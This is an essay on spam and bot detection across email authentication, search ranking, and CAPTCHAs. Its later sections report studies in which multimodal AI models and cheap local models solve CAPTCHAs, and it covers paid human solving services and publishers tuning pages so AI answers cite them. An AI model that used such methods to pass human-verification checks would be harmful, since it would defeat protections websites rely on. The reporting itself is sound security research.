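If the mailing company uses only its own name in the return address and signature, SPF and DKIM can both pass while DMARC fails. The shop can fix this by letting the company sign as shop.example. The owner's instruction in step 3 is only a request. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the specification from the internet standards body IETF, calls it a "preference" that receivers can take into account. That wording comes from the May 2026 revision, which moved DMARC onto the formal standards track after about seven years of work. The revision also lets domain owners set a separate policy for mail from subdomains that don't exist, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

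A DMARC pass shows that the owner of the visible domain authorised the message, but not that the owner is honest or that the reader hasn't mistaken the domain for a similar one. A spammer can buy a domain, set up all three systems and pass every test. Mail from a hijacked account passes too. Still, the sender's name matters a great deal to readers. In an experiment at Indiana University, 16% of students gave up their passwords to a message from an unknown sender at the university, and 72% did when it seemed to come from a friend.

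The larger benefit of authentication is identity binding, which means that a provider can keep a record for each domain. If users report a domain's messages as spam, the provider sends its later messages to the spam folder regardless of their content. A newly registered domain has no record, and providers can limit how much it sends until it has one. A one-dollar domain that lasts for 100,000 messages costs more per message than Storm's pharmacy earned. Bulk spam can therefore be unprofitable even with cheap domains if providers discredit them quickly enough, but a fraudster who hopes to steal $50,000 from one company can afford a new domain for every message.

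### Rules for bulk senders

For years, neither senders nor receivers had much reason to adopt authentication before the other did, which was also the problem with email postage. Large mailbox providers eventually changed this by setting requirements for anyone who wanted to reach their users.

In February 2024 Google began to require SPF or DKIM from everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts. Those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to these accounts need both, plus a DMARC policy, though the weakest policy is enough. Marketing mail must let people unsubscribe with one click. Bulk senders should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and must not let it reach 0.3%. For a sender with 5,000 messages reaching inboxes each day, 0.3% is 15 reports. Yahoo introduced nearly the same rules at the same time but set no numerical threshold for bulk senders.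 In May 2025 Microsoft began to require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail.

Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024, a drop of 265 billion messages. The drop shows that senders complied, but not how much less spam people received. Google was probably already filtering most of the unauthenticated spam, and some of the drop came from legitimate newsletters whose senders set up their signatures. The complaint limit may reduce spam more, because it depends on what recipients think of the mail and a spammer can't meet it by configuring a server correctly.

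Microsoft's Penny Black project had needed everyone to adopt a new system together. Here three companies imposed one on the rest of the world within about 15 months, using standards that had existed for a decade or more. Senders mostly have to do the setup only once, which takes a few directory entries and some technical help. Honest bulk senders can spread that effort over millions of messages, while spammers have to repeat it each time they ruin a domain's reputation and switch to a new one.

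### What AI-written spam has changed

Language models let spammers produce fluent text cheaply just as these rules came in. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda measured how much spammers were using them, based on spam that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They treated mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. By April 2025, their detectors classified 51% of the spam as AI-written. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get someone to send money.

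The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent. Spammers seemed to be using AI mainly to polish their English and try out different wordings. The study covered only mail that Barracuda had caught, so it couldn't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often. It does show that a filter can catch a great deal of AI-written spam without knowing that AI wrote it. Filters can also use the sender's record, the links and other recipients' complaints, which don't depend on who or what wrote the text.

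AI also saves a bulk spammer little, because an advertisement written once and sent to ten million people has almost no writing cost per message. Having a model write each message separately could even lose money. If a message is 200 tokens long and the model costs 40 cents per million tokens, the writing adds $80 per million messages. That is about what it cost to deliver a million messages in 2008, and ten times what Storm's pharmacy earned from them. The response rate would have to rise more than tenfold to cover the added cost. The economics are very different for fraud aimed at a particular person, where the writer used to spend an hour on research and a successful message can bring in thousands of dollars. The low share of AI text in business email compromise suggests that this kind of fraud had only just begun to shift to AI in early 2025.

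Email providers use language models to filter spam too. In November 2024 Google said that a model trained on spam and fraudulent messages was helping Gmail block 20% more spam than before.

### A stable outcome and what it costs

Spam still makes up a large part of email. The security company Kaspersky put its share at about 67% in 2014, 47% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Very little of it reaches Gmail users. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam, and in 2024 that it blocked more than 99.9% of spam, fraud attempts and malware. The first figure is a share of the inbox and the second a share of the spam, but they are nearly equivalent when about half of incoming mail is spam. With the best commercial filters of 2003, spam's share of the inbox was more than 50 times as high.

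These are Google's own figures, and a provider cannot count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise. Even so, the result held for about nine years, through a change in who writes the spam, which is good evidence that the outcome is stable. The filters that read the message never became a stable method, because providers have to keep retraining them. SPF and DKIM come closer, having worked in much the same way for almost 20 years, but their task is easier than identifying spam.

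Spam can also do a lot of harm even when filters miss only a small share of it. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion to business email compromise in 2024, but these messages are so few that they barely affect the percentage of spam a provider misses. Many come from hacked accounts, whose good reputation helps the fraudster.

Spam filters also catch legitimate mail. Google said in 2015 that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. The loss seems to be far greater for newsletters and advertisements that people have signed up for. Validity, a company that helps marketers reach the inbox, has estimated that about one in six marketing emails doesn't get there. Validity benefits from a high estimate, and some recipients may be glad not to see the mail, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the measured loss depends on who defines "wanted".

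Small senders bear more of the burden than large ones. A company that mails millions of people employs specialists to manage its reputation, while a club or a parish may not know that its messages are going to spam. Sending too little mail can also be a problem, because a domain that rarely sends mail has little chance to build a good record. Google permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender after it reaches the 5,000-message threshold even once. Anyone who runs a private mail server has to satisfy Google, Microsoft and Yahoo separately, and can appeal a rejection only to the company that made it.

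## Search spam, 1995 to 2026: from repeated keywords to mass-produced pages

A search spammer can reach many people with one page near the top of the results, while an email spammer has to reach each recipient separately. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a study in which about 80% of searchers looked at no more than the first three pages of results. The contest between spammers and search engines began in the mid-1990s, when search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. Since then, search engines have had to keep adding new kinds of evidence as spammers learned to fake the old ones.

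### From keywords to links

Keyword stuffing means filling a page with popular words so that it matches more searches. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of unrelated keywords to its home page, in colours that hide them from human readers. This works on any search engine that relies on what a page's owner writes on it.

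In 1998 Google's founders published PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages give it. A link from an important page counts for more, and a page with many links divides its influence among them. With N pages in total, the score of page p is

r(p) = α × Σ [r(q) ÷ ω(q)] + (1 − α) ÷ N,

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and α is usually 0.85. The score is roughly the share of time that people would spend on the page if they followed links at random 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

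Links are harder to fake than words, because other people control most of them. But the last term gives every page a small score to pass on, even a page made a minute ago. A spammer can therefore build a link farm, a large group of pages that exist only to link to one target, and pass their combined scores to that target.

### Spreading trust from hand-checked pages

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed a variant called TrustRank that removes this free score. A person checks a small set of pages, and only those that turn out to be good (the "good seeds") start with any score. The formula is otherwise the same:

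t(p) = α × Σ [t(q) ÷ ω(q)] + (1 − α) × d(p),

where d(p) is 1 divided by the number of good seeds if p is one of them, and 0 if it isn't. Good pages seldom link to bad ones, so trust that spreads along links should mostly stay among good pages.

The smallest web in the paper has four pages. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, and page 3 links to both page 2 and page 4. Suppose that page 2 is the only seed and that page 1 is an honest new page that nobody links to yet. Page 4 belongs to a spammer, who got the link from page 3 by posting on its message board. The TrustRank scores are:

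- t₁ = 0
- t₂ = 0.85 × (t₁ + t₃ ÷ 2) + 0.15
- t₃ = 0.85 × t₂
- t₄ = 0.85 × t₃ ÷ 2

Putting the third line into the second gives t₂ = 0.15 ÷ 0.63875, or about 0.23. That makes t₃ about 0.20 and t₄ about 0.08. Now suppose the spammer adds a link farm of four pages that link only to page 4.

| Page | PageRank | PageRank after the link farm | TrustRank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest, new) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
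| 2 (seed) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 3 (honest, with message board) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 (spam) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Four farm pages are enough to move the spam page from third to first in the PageRank ordering. They add nothing to its TrustRank because they have no trust to pass on. But the spam page still gets some trust through the message board, while the honest new page gets none.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They checked 1,250 sites by hand and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed had to belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company, which made the site less likely to deteriorate later. The method therefore depended on who ran the seed sites as well as on what the sites published.

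The researchers then sorted the sites into 20 groups, from the highest PageRank to the lowest, and examined a sample from each. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest group were spam. When they re-sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, they found almost no spam in the top five groups. TrustRank worked much less well further down. In the top ten groups, 14% of the sampled sites were spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites fell outside these groups. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad.

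### Judging pages by their text

Ntoulas and colleagues looked for spam in the text of web pages. They hand-sorted a random sample of 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004 and found that 13.8% were spam.

No single clue was good enough. The best was how well a page compressed, since repetitive text compresses well, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the honest pages. Other clues included very long titles and invented words such as "freemp3", aimed at people who leave out spaces. Pages whose word sequences were unusually likely or unusually unlikely were also more often spam. (Later detectors of AI text use a similar clue.)

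Combining the clues worked much better. The best filter used ten decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the clues, and each new tree gave extra weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified. It caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the legitimate pages, so about 9% of its flags were wrong. That share would vary across the web because spam was more common in some domains than in others. About 70% of the sampled .biz pages were spam, but none of the .edu pages were, so any flag on those .edu pages would have been wrong.

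Ntoulas and colleagues measured these rates on pages whose makers had never seen the filter, and they expected its accuracy to fall as spammers adapted. They didn't think the filter had to be perfect, and they hoped further research would "make effective spam more expensive than genuine content".

### What Panda and Penguin did to websites

Human writers could produce poor pages in bulk without leaving many of these clues. Content farms such as eHow published articles on whatever people were searching for. In February 2011 Google changed its search formula to rank such sites lower (*Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2011). The update, later known as Panda, noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of American searches. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) describes the targets as sites that copied others, added little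 or were "just not very useful".

Google had also just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, although Google had not used the blocking data to build it. This is fairly good evidence that Panda identified sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites also lost their ranking. Two months later, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on blocked sites in some cases (Google, 2011).

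The losses could be severe. *Wave Of Layoffs in Wake of Panda* (Tabke, 2011) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on an online seller of ergonomic products whose sales fell by 40% and which cut its staff from 17 to five. According to Search Engine Land (2013), other companies changed their names or business models, and some closed. It is hard to tell how many of these companies deserved their losses. Search Engine Land's *On MetaFilter Being Penalized By Google* describes small businesses that claimed to have done nothing wrong but, on investigation, turned out to have been buying links. MetaFilter, a long-running discussion site, was a more sympathetic case.

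In April 2012 Google followed with Penguin, which targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google (2012) expected it to noticeably change about 3.1% of searches in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common. Google kept the signals secret so that spammers could not exploit them, but this also made it harder for honest site owners to find out why their rankings had fallen. In practice, Penguin seems to have hit mainly sites with many low-quality links pointing to them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012). By May 2013 Google was on its fourth Penguin release, according to Cutts's *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (2013).

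Site owners don't control who links to them, so if a search engine punishes sites for bad links, a rival could place such links on purpose. In October 2012 Google released a tool that let owners disown links, mainly for owners it had warned about "unnatural links". Google said in answers reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Disavow Link Tool* that it designed its algorithms to prevent this kind of sabotage and that the vast majority of site owners needn't worry.

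### Google stops asking who wrote the page

In 2022 John Mueller, an analyst at Google, said that AI-written pages still counted as automatically generated content and so broke the company's guidelines, according to Shopify's *Can Google detect AI content?*. In February 2023 Google said that it would reward good pages however people produced them, and that using AI would count as spam only if the main purpose was to manipulate rankings (Google, 2023). Google presented this as its long-standing policy. It pointed out that people had worried about mass-produced human writing about ten years earlier, and that nobody would have thought it reasonable to ban all human writing in response.

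In March 2024 Google replaced its rule against "spammy auto-generated content" with one against "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as producing many pages, usually unoriginal and of little value to users, mainly to manipulate search rankings. The rule applies to such content "no matter how it's created". Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) explains that it was no longer always clear whether a page came purely from automation.

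Google had stopped using authorship as a test for spam. It could do this because searchers mostly want a useful page, and authorship was only ever a rough guide to usefulness. A teacher who needs to know whether a student can write still has to determine who wrote the essay. Google still has to judge a publisher's purpose and the value of its pages, which is also difficult, but a site with thousands of pages provides much more evidence than a single essay.

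The Decoder reported that TS2 Space, a Polish company, had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog articles since February 2023. At the 40 cents per million tokens assumed earlier for spam email, generating 300,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would cost $120. Paying writers even $5 per article would cost $1.5 million. Ntoulas and colleagues had hoped to make spam more expensive than genuine writing, but language models have made it cheaper.

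Two other rules from March 2024 cover pages that exploit a site's existing reputation. The first applies to people who buy an expired domain, such as a former medical site, and fill it with casino pages. The second applies to reputable sites that host outsiders' pages with little oversight, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site. Both tactics resemble email fraud from hacked accounts. The European Commission later opened an investigation into how Google enforces its policy against the second tactic. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation "misguided" and says that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

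### A year of product searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues measured search quality from outside the search companies. They ran 7,392 "best [product]" searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

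The main measure was affiliate links, which pay a site when readers click through to a shop or buy something. These links give sites a reason to review products nobody there has tried, though honest reviewers use them too. They appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% of those from Bing and 41% of those from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% of those from ChatNoir and about 2% of the whole collection. ChatNoir's lower figure is probably partly because it returned fewer reviews.

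Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their text was more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was almost perfect (−0.99), but it describes averages over millions of results, and the number of links on a single page barely helps to predict its rank.

Bevendorff and colleagues also classified the most common sites by hand. They judged four of Startpage's to be spam, compared with 14 of Bing's and 19 of DuckDuckGo's. The two people classifying the sites sometimes disagreed about whether one was a magazine, a low-effort review farm or outright spam.

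Spam sites often vanished after Google updated its ranking, but pages with affiliate links slowly became more common again between updates. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing started with more and improved more. However, the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all three engines. AI may have contributed, but Bevendorff and colleagues did not test for it.

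This pattern suggests a different version of the profit condition, in which a spam site makes money if it earns back its cost before the next update removes it. When pages cost almost nothing to write, a site can be profitable even if it lasts only a few weeks.

### AI-written pages on the web and in AI answers

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contain AI text. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown faster since, by 8.1 points a year. Most of the increase came from small businesses, local groups and personal sites with few important links pointing to them. The two least-linked of six tiers hold about 70% of pages and contributed 79% of the growth. Link-based ranking tends to put such pages low in the results, so search engine users probably see less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

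The marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of newly published English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. The total can still rise when that share is flat, because new pages add to the old ones, but this doesn't explain why the rise sped up. The two studies also cover different kinds of pages.

Google now places its own AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman et al., 2026) found them on 51.5% of a representative set of real searches. The paper also compared the sources that Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini used for the same search. On average, any two of them shared fewer than one in five of their combined sources. The ordinary results included more popular sites and more government and educational sites.

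*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. The Overviews cited sites that were more credible than those on the first page of results shown alongside them. But nearly 30% of the cited sites were not on that page, so a spammer who cannot rank highly may still get into the answer. The cited pages also did not support 11% of the claims in the Overviews, and using better sources did little to prevent this.

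Some of the sources that AI tools cite are AI-written. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in which a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. That is lower than the 24% for the web as a whole, but the web estimate includes AI-edited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 28% of 6,258 cited sites had at least one AI-generated page among the citations, and two-thirds of those sites had only one. Blocking only the sites with the most AI-generated pages would therefore miss most of the sites that have any. On health, finance and similar questions, AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for search rank.

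Publishers have also started to practise "generative engine optimization", which means changing a page so that AI answers cite it more prominently. According to research cited in *User First Intelligence*, AI search engines favour what third parties write about a company over the company's own pages more strongly than Google's ordinary search does. As with links in the 1990s, this gives companies a reason to arrange praise that looks independent.

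Google has kept adding rules for ordinary search. In spring 2026, it completed another spam update, announced a penalty for sites that interfere with the browser's back button, and warned against self-serving "best of" lists (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026).

### Whether search ever became stable

No method of detecting search spam has stayed reliable on its own. Links have remained useful the longest, as one kind of evidence among many, but Google was still revising its defences against link schemes 15 years after PageRank appeared. Judging pages by their quality may work for longer than judging whether a person or AI wrote them, because quality will still matter as AI improves. But Google has to keep changing how it measures quality.

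The evidence for a stable outcome is much weaker for search than for email. Google said in April 2024 that its latest changes and earlier efforts had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but it did not say how much there had been before. If such pages had filled 20% of the results, they would still fill 11%. In product searches, where spammers have a strong incentive, Bevendorff and colleagues saw results repeatedly improve and worsen over a single year.

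Search is also harder to measure than email, because users seldom notice what they have missed. Someone who reads a mediocre review of headphones usually doesn't know that a better one was on the fourth page of results.

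## CAPTCHAs, 1997 to 2026: tests that people pass and machines fail

CAPTCHAs are the closest of the older contests to detecting AI text, because they have to determine whether a visitor is a person or a program, whereas Google can rank a page without knowing whether a person wrote it. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The search engine AltaVista built the first practical one in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web pages to its index in bulk. Visitors had to copy slightly distorted letters that the text-recognition software of the day couldn't read.

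### A wager on unsolved problems

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) set out the theory a few years later in *CAPTCHA*. One of their examples was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

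Their definition requires that at least a share α of people pass the test with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η provide a way to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves it and that experts agree a solution would be difficult to find. Nobody can prove that a program will never pass the test, since the human brain can pass it.

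Von Ahn and colleagues called the result a "win-win situation", because either the test works and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They admitted that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA needs to work only for the minute someone takes to answer it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. Once a program can solve one puzzle, a website can switch to another.

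Repeating the test also helps. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, while a person who passes 90% of the time still does so 81% of the time. With enough rounds and a suitable pass mark, a website can widen any gap between people and programs as much as it likes, provided that people do better on a single test.

Breaking a CAPTCHA was good news for researchers but made more work for the websites that depended on it. When researchers cracked Gimpy, a puzzle of distorted words, Blum was delighted, according to *Up to the Challenge*, a 2002 article in SIAM News. Udi Manber of Yahoo, which used a version of the puzzle, was pleased as an academic but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

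### From distorted words to street scenes

Yahoo's CAPTCHA, EZ-Gimpy, showed a single distorted word. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) identified the word 92% of the time. It also solved the harder Gimpy, which required three words, 33% of the time. Even that rate would be bad for a website's security, because a program that succeeds a third of the time has a 70% chance of passing at least once in three tries. *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (Moy et al., 2004) raised the rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99%.

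Websites responded with heavier distortion, which worked for about ten years. Then in 2014 a Google system built to read house numbers in Street View photographs solved 99.8% of distorted-text puzzles. Under the wager, attacks on CAPTCHAs were supposed to advance AI, but here AI advanced for other reasons and broke the CAPTCHA as a side effect.

Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, switched to pictures that year. Visitors had to pick out every image that showed, for example, a bus or a fire hydrant. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) points out that researchers had beaten image puzzles four years before the switch. By 2016 a program could solve about 71% of Google's. Google's changes to the pictures then made the known attacks fail most of the time, but *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported an 83% success rate with a different kind of software.

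*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a program whose final version passed the test every time. Each configuration had only 50 to 100 runs, so the true pass rate could be below 100%. The program needed an average of 2.7 puzzles to pass, compared with 3.5 for a human volunteer under the same conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. Its image classifier labelled only 82% of pictures correctly, but that was enough because a visitor who gets one puzzle wrong is given another.

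### When the machines do better than the people

Harder puzzles also stop people. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds popular websites use, and compared their results with those of the best published attacks.

| Test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
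|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 15 | 98% |

The comparison slightly favors the programs. Their figures come from separate papers, each reporting a successful attack. For distorted text, people's "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with each other, and ignoring capitalization raises it to 73–93%. *Dazed & Confused*, which studied people using a real website, found that they solved reCAPTCHA's images in about 10 seconds, faster than the program in the table. Still, these numbers show nothing close to the wide gap that the 2003 definition requires.

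Repeating a CAPTCHA now increases a program's advantage over people. If people pass hCaptcha 81% of the time and a program passes 98% of the time, requiring three passes in a row would let in 53% of the people's attempts and 94% of the program's.

In a follow-up study, 30% of the participants who started gave up, even though Searles and colleagues were paying them. Solving times rose with age by about 0.09 seconds per year, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old.

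### A dollar per thousand

People were solving CAPTCHAs for money long before software could solve every one. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight services that passed the puzzles to workers, mostly in Asia and Eastern Europe. Retail prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand answers. At most services, 86–89% of answers were right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

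Advertised wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell from up to $10 per thousand in 2007 to about $1.50 in mid-2008, and were often $0.75 by 2010. New puzzles did little to stop the solving services. In December 2009, Microsoft introduced one that asked visitors to tell cats from dogs, and within about five weeks a service was offering to solve it for $4 per thousand.

Motoyama and colleagues thought, with good reason at the time, that websites had largely won against software. In most security contests the attacker makes new material and the defender has to recognise it, which is harder. CAPTCHAs reverse those roles. Suppose it costs $10,000 to write a program that solves one type of puzzle 30% of the time. If people are paid $0.50 per thousand solved puzzles, the program has to make more than 65 million attempts before it becomes cheaper than hiring them. A website that notices the attack can change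 its puzzle well before then. The owner of one solving service called software "a big waste of time" after trying it.

The price has hardly changed since. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found in *C-FRAME* that services charged $1 to $4 per thousand solutions more than a decade later, even for newer tests that also track the visitor's behavior. They posed as workers on two services for 92 days and recorded 425,257 requests to solve CAPTCHAs on 1,417 sites. About 60% were for Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts.

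### Models that nobody trained on the puzzle

General-purpose AI removes the advantage websites get from changing the puzzle. A program trained on 13 kinds of object can't recognize a fourteenth when a website adds it, but a model that can follow ordinary instructions can follow the new one too.

In December 2025, *COGNITION* (2025) reported that multimodal models (which take in pictures as well as text) solved an average of 42.3% of puzzles on the first try, across models and puzzle types. Six months later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle on simulated web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and the weakest model 9%. Opus did worst at clicking icons in the right order, solving 56%. Scores fell when models also had to reach the answer through a plausible series of actions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released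 stronger models since.

Designers can still find tasks that people do better than machines. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 27 new types, with tasks such as following motion over time or dragging pieces into place. People solved nearly all of them, while the AI agents tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The same generation of models had scored 80–100% on older logic puzzles. The gap may be real, but the designers picked these types partly because the models of early 2026 failed them, and the distorted words used in 2003 also looked safe at the time.

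The cheapest attack of 2026 used free models on an ordinary laptop rather than a leading model. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions this way, or 92.6%. In separate tests with strict marking, the models fully solved only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other. Google seems to mark more leniently, and it lets visitors keep trying. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave puzzles to a commercial AI assistant, which did better but cost 15 to 27 cents per puzzle. That is at least $150 per thousand puzzles, far more than human workers charge.

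The free models compete with those workers on price. Allowing for failed sessions, the laptop would pass about 830 times a day. If a computer costs a dollar a day, as Laurie and Clayton assumed for spammers, that comes to $1.20 per thousand passes, almost exactly the human price. The cost could be much lower if one machine ran several sessions at once, since recognising the pictures takes only a small part of each session.

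### Which abuses the price still deters

A CAPTCHA therefore adds roughly a tenth of a cent to the cost of each visit for someone using a program to enter a website. Whether this matters depends on how much a visit is worth to that person. The first two rows of this table use the Storm pharmacy's revenue of $7.86 per million messages, and the others use invented figures.

| What one solved puzzle allows | Average revenue | Worth 0.1 cents? |
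|---|---|---|
| An email account that sends 50 pharmacy ads before it is closed | 0.04 cents | No |
| An email account that sends 1,000 | 0.8 cents | Yes |
| Trying a stolen password, if 1 in 5,000 opens a $2 account | 0.04 cents | No |
| Trying a stolen password, if 1 in 500 does | 0.4 cents | Yes |
| Buying a concert ticket to resell at a $50 profit | $50 | Yes |

The spammer breaks even at about 127 messages per account, so a CAPTCHA works best alongside something else that closes accounts quickly. Motoyama and colleagues recommended using it this way, as friction before more expensive checks. A CAPTCHA does nothing to stop ticket resellers, and it wouldn't have protected the 1999 poll, since solving CAPTCHAs for all 21,156 of MIT's votes would have cost about $21.

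CAPTCHAs also cost honest visitors far more than attackers. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, a 20-second puzzle costs them about 8 cents, or 80 times what it costs an attacker. Proof-of-work postage had a similar problem, but the honest sender's computer did the work.

### Scoring the visitor instead

Google had started moving away from puzzles by 2014. A script on the page collects signals such as mouse movements, cookies and browsing history, which Google uses to estimate how likely the visitor is to be human. reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, has no puzzle and gives the website a score between 0 and 1. The website decides what to do with the score. Cloudflare's Turnstile, introduced in 2022, also works without picture puzzles.

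In tests by Plesner and colleagues, a browser with a real user's history and a signed-in Google account faced 2.7 puzzles on average, compared with 8.4 for a browser without them. Judging visitors by their history is closer to identity binding than to a test of intelligence. It also breaks the 2003 paper's requirement that a CAPTCHA stay secure even if everyone knows how it works.

Risk scores require one company to track people across many websites, and they penalize anyone who deletes cookies, uses a privacy tool or has just bought a computer. The usual answer to these objections is to let visitors with low scores prove themselves by solving a puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb argue that this fallback has become the weakest part of the system, because it sends suspicious programs straight to a test they can pass. Removing it would shut out the people it exists for. Scores don't stop hired workers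 either, since the services Nguyen and colleagues studied also sell access to pages without puzzles.

### Proof from a device

Device attestation tests the hardware instead of the user. A chip in a phone or computer holds a secret key from the manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement that the device is genuine and its software unaltered. This proves that a real device is present, but it could be one of hundreds on a rack. If a spammer can use a $50 phone to verify 100 accounts a day for a year, the phone adds 0.14 cents to the cost of each account, about as much as a CAPTCHA does. The manufacturer therefore has to limit how often each device can be used for verification.

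A signature from a particular device could also let websites track it. Privacy Pass, which began in 2017 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from endless puzzles, prevents this with tokens that an issuer signs without seeing them. One version works as follows, with tiny numbers in place of the enormous ones used in practice:

1. The browser picks a random token, 9, and a secret number, 2, to disguise it. It multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, divides by 55 and sends the issuer the remainder, 17.
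2. The issuer checks that the visitor has passed some test. It then raises 17 to the power of its secret key, 27, divides by 55 and returns the remainder, 8.
3. The browser removes the disguise by dividing 8 by 2, which gives the signature, 4.
4. The browser later shows a website 9 and 4. The site calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 9, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 17 and 8 but not 9 and 4. Any other request it signed could equally have been 9 disguised with a different secret number, so it can't tell whose token this is. Websites reject tokens they have already seen.

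Apple has built tokens of this kind into iPhones and Macs since 2022. Apple checks the device, and another company signs the token. The IETF, which also maintains the email standards, published Privacy Pass as a standard in 2024. The tokens limit tracking fairly well, but they let device makers decide which devices qualify. In 2023 Google proposed a related system for its Chrome browser. Critics, including Mozilla, which makes Firefox, feared that websites would refuse anyone with unusual software. Google suggested withholding the proof on a small share of visits so that sites couldn't depend on it, but dropped the whole proposal that November.

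### Signed bots and certified people

Many programs now visit websites because a person asked them to. Over half of all traffic is automated, according to figures cited by Sivakorn and Gottlieb, and a shop that blocks all of it may turn away customers' AI assistants. In 2025, Cloudflare began promoting Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign each request in the name of its operator's domain, much as DKIM does for email. A site can then keep a record for each operator. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests that year.

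Signing identifies only bots whose operators want them recognised, so an unsigned request might come from a person or from a bot whose operator is hiding it. Some developers also worry that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, will decide which bots are acceptable. Supporters point out that any website can check a signature without Cloudflare's help, but small sites may well let their provider decide.

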